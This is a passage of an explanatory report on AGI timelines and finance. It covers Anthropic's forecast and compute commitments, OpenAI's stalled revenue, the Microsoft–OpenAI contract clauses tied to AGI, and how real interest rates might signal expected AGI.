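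Anthropic has published a date by which it can be proved wrong, which is usually cited as evidence that its forecast is more than a sales pitch. Greenblatt gives the company some credit for this, but wishes that its forecasts were more precise and included intermediate steps. The date is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the softer wordings of the forecast let Anthropic argue that it wasn't wrong. The company also sold its shares more than seven months before July 2027, when Greenblatt will judge the forecast, and it keeps the money whatever he concludes.

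The prospectus is better evidence of sincerity than the date is. Its general warnings prove little, because investors can sue over dangers a company failed to disclose, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. The November changes are harder to explain as promotion. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an acceleration in its own research, an awkward admission to make while asking investors to trust its oversight. It disclosed in an amended filing that it had decided it had met the threshold, but Zinner found no announcement of this in its newsroom or on its policy page, and a company trying to excite investors would be unlikely to leave such news in a filing.

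Outside evidence also supports part of what Anthropic says. Bot Mutiny reports that METR independently estimated that progress had about doubled, and that it took no payment for its assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. The estimate supports the claim of faster research but provides little evidence about whether powerful AI will exist by March 2027.

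A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not show that the forecast is false. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much, but superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were less accurate. An investor who dismissed everything Anthropic said in 2023 because it was raising money would have missed one of the most profitable investments on record. Believing all of it, however, would now mean expecting a permanent winner, and powerful AI within about three months.

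If powerful AI has not arrived by the middle of 2027, Greenblatt wants the people who predicted it to say openly that they were wrong and to change their views. This would help outsiders tell whether such forecasts are sincere beliefs or salesmanship.

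## Buying computing capacity ahead of demand

Anthropic risked little by publishing a forecast, but it also had to order chips, electricity and buildings to match. Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A laboratory must therefore decide in 2026 how much computing it will pay for in 2027 and 2028, before it knows what customers will spend. In April 2026 Anthropic made a longer-term deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity from 2027 to 2031, according to the finance site inter.capital. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

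A short horizon makes such orders much riskier. A laboratory that expects AGI in ten years can add capacity as its sales grow, but one that expects it in two has to order now for sales it doesn't have yet. It then has to pay on the agreed date even if those sales don't come.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory with revenue of $10 billion a year expects tenfold growth and orders computing capacity that costs $60 billion a year. A more cautious laboratory in the same position orders capacity that costs $20 billion a year. Amodei gave Patel a simplified model in which each dollar of computing used to serve customers supports three dollars of revenue. The table uses that ratio, assumes all remaining capacity goes to research, and ignores salaries and other costs.

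| What customers want to buy | Result of ordering $60 billion | Result of ordering $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Profit of $40 billion; $27 billion of capacity for research | Profit of $40 billion; nothing for research; $40 billion of sales lost |
| $50 billion | Loss of $10 billion; $43 billion for research | Profit of $30 billion; $3 billion for research |
| $30 billion | Loss of $30 billion; $50 billion for research | Profit of $10 billion; $10 billion for research |

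With the larger order, the laboratory loses money even if its revenue grows fivefold in a year, a rate that would be extraordinary in almost any other industry. If revenue only triples, the loss is three times the laboratory's revenue when it placed the order.

The growth may come late. Suppose revenue is $30 billion in the first year and $100 billion in the second. Over the two years the laboratory takes in $130 billion and pays $120 billion for computing, so the order was worthwhile. But it must first raise $30 billion from investors who can see that sales are less than a third of the forecast. If they refuse, the laboratory goes bankrupt, even though its revenue would have reached the forecast about a year later.

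The smaller order is profitable in every row, and its disadvantage appears only when demand is high. If customers want to buy $100 billion's worth, the cautious laboratory can sell them at most $60 billion, and only by using every chip it has. It would then make as much profit as the laboratory that placed the larger order, but would have no chips left to train a new model. Keeping half its chips for research would cut its revenue to $30 billion. It could rent extra computing at short notice, but its competitors would probably be short of chips too, so the price would be high.

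### Amodei's case for restraint

Patel had asked why Anthropic, which expected powerful AI by early 2027, wasn't buying as much computing as it could. Amodei replied that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest cloud companies.

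Amodei was more confident about the technology than about the sales. He gave at least a 95% chance that powerful AI, which he called a "country of geniuses in a data center", would arrive within ten years, and about an even chance that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps three. Large revenues might follow a year or two later, or possibly five. Because the two delays add up, a laboratory could be right about the technology and still fail. Amodei said that a laboratory that ordered computing capacity for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if powerful AI arrived in mid-2028.

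He called this a "hellish demand prediction problem" and thought that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet". In his view, a laboratory profits when it underestimates demand and loses money when it overestimates it. Profit would then result partly from forecasting error, so it would be weak evidence of whether a laboratory has finished investing.

Patel objected that real geniuses would be worth trillions of dollars even if no company hired them, because they could start their own firms or work on AI research for Anthropic. He thought Amodei was ordering computing capacity as if he expected AI to be producing trillions of dollars of value in ten years, not two. Amodei answered that each additional dollar spent on research computing adds less than the one before. A rival that spent $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would gain something, but might go bankrupt before it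 could benefit. Amodei still expected the industry to have trillions in revenue before 2030.

Diminishing returns are a good reason to buy computing capacity cautiously if AI progress stays gradual, but a weaker one if AI begins to improve itself, as Anthropic's own strategy assumes. A rival with three times the capacity might then build a lead that the more cautious company could not close.

### The case for spending more

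Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in September 2025 that investing too slowly was a greater risk than overspending. Molla's *Zuckerberg* reports his remarks on the podcast Access. He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, and said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate, obviously". But he argued that a company that prepared for superintelligence in five years would be badly placed if it turned out to be possible in three.

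Meta had by then pledged at least $600 billion for American data centres and infrastructure through 2028. Its finance chief said the sum covers all of its US data-centre building and domestic operations, including new staff (Fortune, 2025). Only part of the money is therefore a bet on superintelligence.

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because Meta could survive a mistake that would destroy Anthropic. Meta made an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, so a $200 billion loss would equal about two and a half years of profit. For Anthropic at the start of 2026, the same sum equaled twenty years of revenue. Zuckerberg's argument also depends on latecomers being unable to catch up. If a company can get almost the same abilities from an open model a few months later, being late does much less harm than he feared.

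OpenAI took on larger commitments with far less income. In November 2025 Sam Altman said they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of that year. He argued that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that too little would hurt it more. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company run by Masayoshi Son, provided much of the money. In January 2025 it joined OpenAI and others in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and took responsibility for the financing. At the launch, Son said AGI was coming very soon.

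### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic ordered too little computing capacity in advance, which raised its costs in 2026. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, about twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity from its multi-year deals.

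A shortage of computing capacity reduced Anthropic's profits in the third quarter but did not endanger the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts its spending on short-term capacity at $5 billion. Anthropic would have broken even if that capacity had been about 11% cheaper. It would also have made a profit without $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the expensive short-term capacity.

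In Amodei's simplified model, a laboratory that orders too little computing capacity makes a large profit but does less research. Anthropic rented more capacity and gave up some of that profit.

Anthropic's sales had grown faster than its orders for computing capacity for more than a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter was about $68 billion, already past the fivefold growth that Amodei had used as his disappointing case. Another quarter of 47% growth would bring it to about $100 billion, his tenfold case. Anthropic earned this revenue with models that fall short of its own description of powerful AI, so its revenue forecast did not depend on its AGI forecast.

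### Why the commitments are $800 billion or $900 billion

Anthropic has since ordered on a far larger scale. Published totals differ because writers included different contracts and used successive versions of the prospectus.

Commentators drew different totals for Anthropic's spending on compute from its filing of 26 October. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 to as much as $150 billion for capacity that starts later. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes leases on chips and reaches as much as $750 billion. Parekh went through the filing supplier by supplier and arrived at about $800 billion, as did Mowshowitz. Parekh included $161 billion of five-year leases, arranged through Broadcom, on systems that use Google's chips.

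The $895.4 billion figure is Anthropic's own total, from its amended filing of 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that it covers purchases and leases, including agreements signed after 30 September and leases that have not started. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure, so other spending does not explain the gap of about $95 billion.

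| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $800 billion | Computing commitments that readers added up from the 26 October filing |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments in the 2 November filing, nearly all for computing |
| $900.9 billion | The same total in the 10 November filing |
| $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion | The 10 November total plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed price |

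Anthropic will spread these payments over nearly twenty years. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The expected spending after the first year averages about $117 billion a year through 2030. If computing still takes 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need revenue of about $244 billion a year, or 3.6 times its third-quarter rate. That is demanding but far below the trillions that continued tenfold growth would bring, so the orders are consistent with the restraint Amodei described.

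The company could survive a pause in growth for some time. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its computing bill from late 2027 would exceed its revenue by an average of about $50 billion a year. The reserves could cover that gap for about three years, not counting salaries and other costs.

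Falling revenue would be more dangerous. Kahn points out that most of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Discounts and cheaper new models also reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. In the worked example, a price cut has the same effect as a shortfall in customers, because the laboratory pays the same for capacity whatever it charges.

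### OpenAI misses its plan

OpenAI had the opposite problem in December 2026. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal plan, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that in October the company had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

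OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in early 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion.

Reports blame the stagnation in revenue partly on GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending by developers who build on AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But revenue had already been flat for weeks when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the model can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic and Google were also competing hard for the same customers.

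The shortfall reflects a different risk from the one Amodei described. AI was improving quickly and total demand was growing, but OpenAI's customers could choose another company's model. A laboratory may be right about when AI will become valuable and still order too much computing capacity because it overestimates its share of sales. It could also win that share back. GPT-6 was popular enough in September that OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter.

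A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, more than three times the cash it expects to use in 2027. But raising more money has become harder. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Huxiu.

OpenAI had already lowered its plans. In February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, or about $120 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. That is close to what Anthropic has committed for the same period, but OpenAI has less revenue to pay for it. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't publish a full account of which contracts it could cancel.

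### Meta and SoftBank

Meta has spent faster than it first suggested. In July 2025 its finance chief predicted another year of "similarly significant" growth in capital spending, Fortune (2025) reported. By January 2026 the forecast for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion, up from about $72 billion in 2025. So far the spending has not put Meta among the three companies with the strongest public models. But Zuckerberg was spending in case superintelligence arrived early, and his pledge runs to the end of 2028, so it is too soon to say whether the money was wasted.

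SoftBank's result depends largely on OpenAI. SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, sold all its Nvidia shares that October to help pay for its AI plans, and agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion. OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it is seeking from new investors. This is a bad sign for SoftBank but not yet a loss. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and their price will be a much better measure of how SoftBank's investment has done. Unlike Meta, SoftBank has no large advertising business to cover losses, and it borrowed part of the money it invested.

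### Contract terms that limit the damage

An exit clause can turn a long commitment into a short one. Under a contract that SpaceX disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. Inter.capital reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic would owe at most about $3.75 billion after deciding to leave. But SpaceX owns a competing laboratory, xAI, and would have most reason to take its chips back during a shortage, when Anthropic would struggle to replace them.

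Only some of Anthropic's orders allow exits of this kind. EconoTimes reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts with termination rights or contracts that will begin only if certain conditions are met.

Take-or-pay contracts are much stricter, because the buyer owes a minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic's minimums are $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, which protects it if a data centre is late, but not if customer demand grows more slowly than it expected.

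With milestone-based funding, an investor pays in stages. In April 2026 Amazon promised Anthropic another $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow at about the time its bills begin. The facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's share sale.

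Staged payments limit an investor's losses if a plan fails early. They protect a laboratory less reliably, because weak sales may cause it to miss a milestone and lose the funding just when it needs it. Borrowing against delivery helps with the timing of payments, but the laboratory must still repay the loan.

Anthropic is also trying to get firmer promises from its customers. Kahn reports that it offers lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending and no right to cancel. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, far less than the $276 billion in minimums that Anthropic owes the three cloud companies.

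Suppliers also bear some of the risk. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and Anthropic's promise to pay allows them to finance the construction. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so it may still owe money for electricity long after the chip leases end. Investors in these suppliers watch the laboratories' sales. On 4 December, as news of OpenAI's flat revenue spread, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell by 12%.

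## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI tied contract payments to the arrival of AGI, as well as to the dates, deliveries or sales that AI companies usually use. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and was for years its exclusive cloud provider. In return, Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI.

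### The original clause

When the partnership began in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

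OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI, quoted by VentureBeat, said such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models.

*Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* explains that the cut-off was meant to prevent Microsoft from gaining too much power through unlimited access to OpenAI's technology. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found this an easy concession in 2019, because it wanted technology it could sell within a few years and AGI seemed far off.

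### Capped returns

OpenAI also capped investors' returns when it created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing and staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Profits above the caps would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI warned investors that it might be difficult to know what role money would play after AGI. In notes from the Musk trial, Lopatto quotes an email in which Sam Altman wrote that draft terms made clear to investors that "they should never expect a profit". Investors would therefore lose their money if the company failed, but if it succeeded completely, their return might not buy anything they needed. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's board pays the investors their capped return and says goodbye, and a benign superintelligence then makes everyone so prosperous that nobody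 needs Microsoft products.

Microsoft's cap was still generous. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a target of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times its money. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, plus inflation, until OpenAI had paid it, a rate that would double the target in less than four years. OpenAI owed its investors up to $275 billion in total before the annual increases, and each increase delayed the point at which the remaining profits would go to the non-profit.

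### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had added a financial test for AGI in an unpublished 2023 agreement. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could claim, which OpenAI's documents put at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this test was added to the one in OpenAI's charter, so a system had to both outperform people and be able to earn that money. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

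The financial test protected Microsoft from losing its rights before it had earned its return. It also made the definition of AGI depend on the terms of Microsoft's investment. If the threshold rose with Microsoft's target, a system that qualified as AGI in 2025 might not have qualified in 2029, when the target would have been about twice as high.

OpenAI stood to gain from a low threshold for AGI, because a declaration would free it from sharing its best technology with Microsoft, which benefited from a high threshold. Even the threat of a declaration gave OpenAI bargaining power. In July 2025 the companies were arguing over the definition, and OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI, according to Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already dismissed self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark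 hacking". Reuters reports that he preferred to wait for the world economy to grow by 10% a year, a standard that would have let Microsoft keep its rights for a very long time.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI could still withhold from Microsoft under the 2023 agreement. At the trial, Musk's lawyer said the agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. But in October 2025 OpenAI listed rights to models built after AGI among the terms that had changed, which suggests Microsoft's earlier rights to them were at least incomplete.

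### The amendment of October 2025

The companies rewrote the contract when OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social mission as well as profit. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval and would have lost up to $10 billion if it had missed a year-end deadline. This gave Microsoft a strong negotiating position.

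The most prominent change was an independent expert panel that would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide when to declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies didn't name the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would use. The panel could reject a declaration, but the published terms didn't allow it to act before OpenAI made one.

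Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including those built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. The rights would be exclusive only until AGI. This removed most of the original clause's effect, because Microsoft could now keep selling OpenAI's newest products after a declaration of AGI.

The rules for research were less favourable to Microsoft. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI (2025) classed models meant only for internal use as research. After verification, OpenAI could therefore have built a stronger model for its own researchers and kept it from Microsoft. Microsoft's licence through 2032 would have helped only if OpenAI turned the model into a product. For a laboratory that hoped to automate its own research, the right to withhold such a model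 may have been the most valuable one that still depended on AGI.

OpenAI would also keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but it could spread the payments over a longer period. Reuters puts the share at about 20%.

Other terms made each company less dependent on the other. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay below a limit on computing power, which was far above what the leading models of the time required. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but Microsoft gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers before OpenAI could accept them.

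The conversion also ended the caps on returns. Microsoft exchanged its claim on profits for about 27% of the new company, a stake then worth $135 billion, and OpenAI states that all stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in value. If AGI made OpenAI worth $5 trillion, Microsoft's stake would be worth $1.35 trillion. The old cap, after two annual increases, would have limited its claim to about $130 billion. The change gave Microsoft a strong reason to hope for AGI, which under the original terms had mostly been a threat to its licence.

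### From "unchanged" to gone in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that day that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

Amazon's investment was also conditional, with $15 billion to be paid at first and $35 billion once OpenAI met certain milestones. Reuters cites a report by The Information that the money might depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Amazon had paid in full by the end of July, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI had neither gone public nor formally declared AGI by then, so either the report left out another condition or Amazon decided not to wait.

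The companies amended their agreement again on 27 April. The table compares the terms that had depended on AGI with those that replaced them.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Licence to models and products | Runs through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; no longer exclusive |
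| Rights to research methods | End when a panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 | Absent from the announcement |

OpenAI (2026) said the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The phrase itself covers only the payments, and the announcement does not mention the panel. But Greg Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports the broader interpretation.

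Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it made from reselling them. Foley points out that OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon and Google, so Microsoft was partly approving what was happening anyway.

### What a contract needs from a trigger

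If an event ends payments worth billions of dollars, both sides must be able to tell whether it has happened. Neither side should be able to cause or prevent it just to gain money. If deciding whether it has happened requires judgement, someone with no stake in the result should decide.

Reuters describes how other industries learned this. Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years disputing what their agreement covered, and newer bonds often use a measurement, such as wind speed at a particular place, to determine whether investors lose money. Buyers of biotechnology companies often promise an extra payment if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a given date. The regulator follows its own procedures and has no stake in whether the seller gets paid.

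The 2019 clause failed all of these tests. It relied on the charter's hard-to-measure definition, and it left the decision to OpenAI's board even though OpenAI had a large financial stake in the outcome. Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI" and a few days later called this a "spiritual" statement, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Such a loose standard may be harmless in an interview, but the original terms would have let the board act on it.

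The reported test was the ability to generate $100 billion in profit, which is harder to verify than actual profits that accountants can audit. OpenAI might have argued that a new model could earn the money if sold widely, and Microsoft would have answered with a different sales forecast. Even a test based on actual profits would have been open to influence, because OpenAI bought much of its computing from Microsoft and the price it paid affected its profits.

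Profit is also a poor measure of AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from advertising with a fairly limited system, or build AGI and use it only for research. This mattered less to Microsoft, which mainly wanted to be sure of a return on its investment.

The expert panel improved the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI more than it improved the definition of AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but it still controlled when the panel would meet, and the panel's neutrality depended on a selection process that the companies kept private. Unlike the drug regulator, the panel would have had no established procedure and no purpose beyond this one contract. Its members would have had to apply a definition that experts disagree about while two of the world's most valuable companies waited for the answer.

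The 2030 date and the total cap in the April agreement can be checked with just a calendar and a running total. But they do nothing about the danger OpenAI wanted the clause to guard against. If OpenAI builds AGI before the end of 2032 and sells it, Microsoft will have a licence to it, although other companies can now have one too.

### If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2026

Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in autumn 2026 and the panel, under the terms that required one, had agreed by the end of the year. With OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, the 20% revenue share at stake would have been about $10 billion a year, or $40 billion from 2027 through 2030 if revenue stayed flat.

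| Terms | Effect on Microsoft | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 clause | Loses any right to the new system but keeps earlier models | Keeps the new system to itself and probably faces a lawsuit |
| 2023 profit threshold | Can argue that OpenAI has not met it | Must show that a company losing $13.5 billion a quarter could earn about $100 billion |
| October 2025 amendment | Loses about $40 billion in shared revenue by 2030, its research rights and its exclusivity | Saves the same sum and can keep internal models to itself |
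| April 2026 agreement | Loses nothing | Saves nothing |

Under the 2019 clause, Microsoft's loss would have depended on how much better the new system was than the last one. Microsoft could have kept selling the older models or bought better ones from Anthropic. OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's data centres to run its AGI, giving it reason to negotiate even if its board had the legal power to leave the deal.

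Under the October terms, OpenAI had much more to gain than Microsoft had to lose, relative to each company's size. An extra $10 billion a year would have covered more than a fifth of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026, but it is less than 3% of Microsoft's annual revenue. Microsoft would also have recovered perhaps a quarter of its loss as a shareholder, because OpenAI would have been worth more without the payments.

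A declaration of AGI never threatened most of Microsoft's income from OpenAI. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the third quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue. Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's sales can account for no more than about $2.5 billion of that. The rest presumably came mostly from cloud services, which OpenAI would need with or without AGI. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in cloud orders, or about $280 billion, according to Foley. Microsoft therefore has more to lose if OpenAI runs short of money than if it declares AGI.

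### Too vague, or too close

Neither company has explained in detail why it dropped the AGI condition. The April announcement mentions simplicity and "greater predictability", which is consistent with two different explanations.

One explanation for removing the AGI term is that AGI was too vague to price. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and proposed to "define what that means" then. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* treats the April agreement as confirmation that declaring AGI no longer matters. A company that hopes to sell shares to the public has a particular reason to remove such a term. Buyers would have had to value the business without knowing whether it would owe Microsoft a fifth of its revenue,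 which depended on the opinion of a panel they knew nothing about.

The other explanation is that AGI was now too close for the companies to leave its effect on their contract unresolved. On the day of the Amazon deal, Altman told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI thought of AGI as "a near term thing" and was not making new deals that stopped when it arrived. A supplier or investor who expects AGI in two years will pay little for rights that end with it. The old clause was also riskier if a declaration of AGI was likely soon, because the two companies would have had to settle their disagreement about the definition while large sums depended on it.

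These explanations are compatible. The definition was just as vague in 2019, but the companies could ignore this while nobody expected to use the clause. Altman's remark is only modest evidence that OpenAI expected AGI soon, since he made it while announcing a $110 billion investment and declined in the same interview to give a date.

The timing also suggests a commercial motive. The term AGI was about as vague in February 2026 as in April, so its vagueness alone doesn't explain why the contract changed then. OpenAI had a new partner, Amazon, that wanted to sell OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's exclusive rights were in the way. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that by June Microsoft was also building frontier models that would compete with OpenAI's. Once both companies wanted other partners, they had to renegotiate anyway, and replacing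 an argument about AGI with a date made the new agreement easier to reach.

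## What interest rates and share prices say about AGI soon

Unlike the founders and companies described so far, most bond investors have no stake in AI, but they lend for ten or thirty years and so need some view of what the world will be like by then. In early December 2026 they were lending to the US government for ten years at about 2.9% above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this real interest rate can be used to forecast AI, because investors who expected AI to transform the economy soon would demand a much higher rate.

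### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

Chow and his co-authors consider AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. Both prospects give people less reason to save, because someone who expects to be much richer in a few years would rather spend more now, and someone who expects to die by then has no use for savings. When fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, the interest rate rises.

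To work out how far it rises, suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and C₁ next year. An extra unit is worth C^−γ to a household that already consumes C, so it matters less to the rich. Lending one unit costs the household C₀^−γ now. Next year it gets back 1 + r units, each worth C₁^−γ, and it discounts them by a factor β because it prefers to have things sooner. The household is content with what it lends when the cost equals the expected benefit:

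C₀^−γ = β × (1 + r) × E[C₁^−γ]

If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀. Substituting this and rearranging gives

1/(1 + r) = β × E[(1 + g)^−γ]

Here r is the one-year real interest rate, and E is the probability-weighted average over every outcome the household thinks possible. β measures patience, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

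This example uses γ = 1 and β = 1/1.01, which means people discount next year by 1%. If everyone expects 2% growth, 1 + r = 1.01 × 1.02, and the interest rate is 3.0%. If they instead expect a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2%, the average of 1/(1 + growth) is 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30 = 0.959, and the rate rises to 5.3%. Extinction would add zero to the average, because a repayment after it is worth nothing to anyone.

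| What people expect next year | One-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3.0% |
| 90% chance of 2% growth, 10% chance of 30% growth | 5.3% |
| 89% chance of 2% growth, 10% chance of 30% growth, 1% chance of extinction | 6.4% |
| 95% chance of 2% growth, 5% chance of extinction | 8.4% |

A high rate would therefore show that investors expected something drastic without showing whether they expected riches or death.

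For a plan with a two-year horizon, the ten-year rate is more useful, because it also covers the years after AGI would arrive. Suppose people see some chance that AGI arrives in two years and that consumption then grows by 30% a year for the next eight. Otherwise it grows by 2% throughout. The same formula, applied to a loan of ten years, gives these rates:

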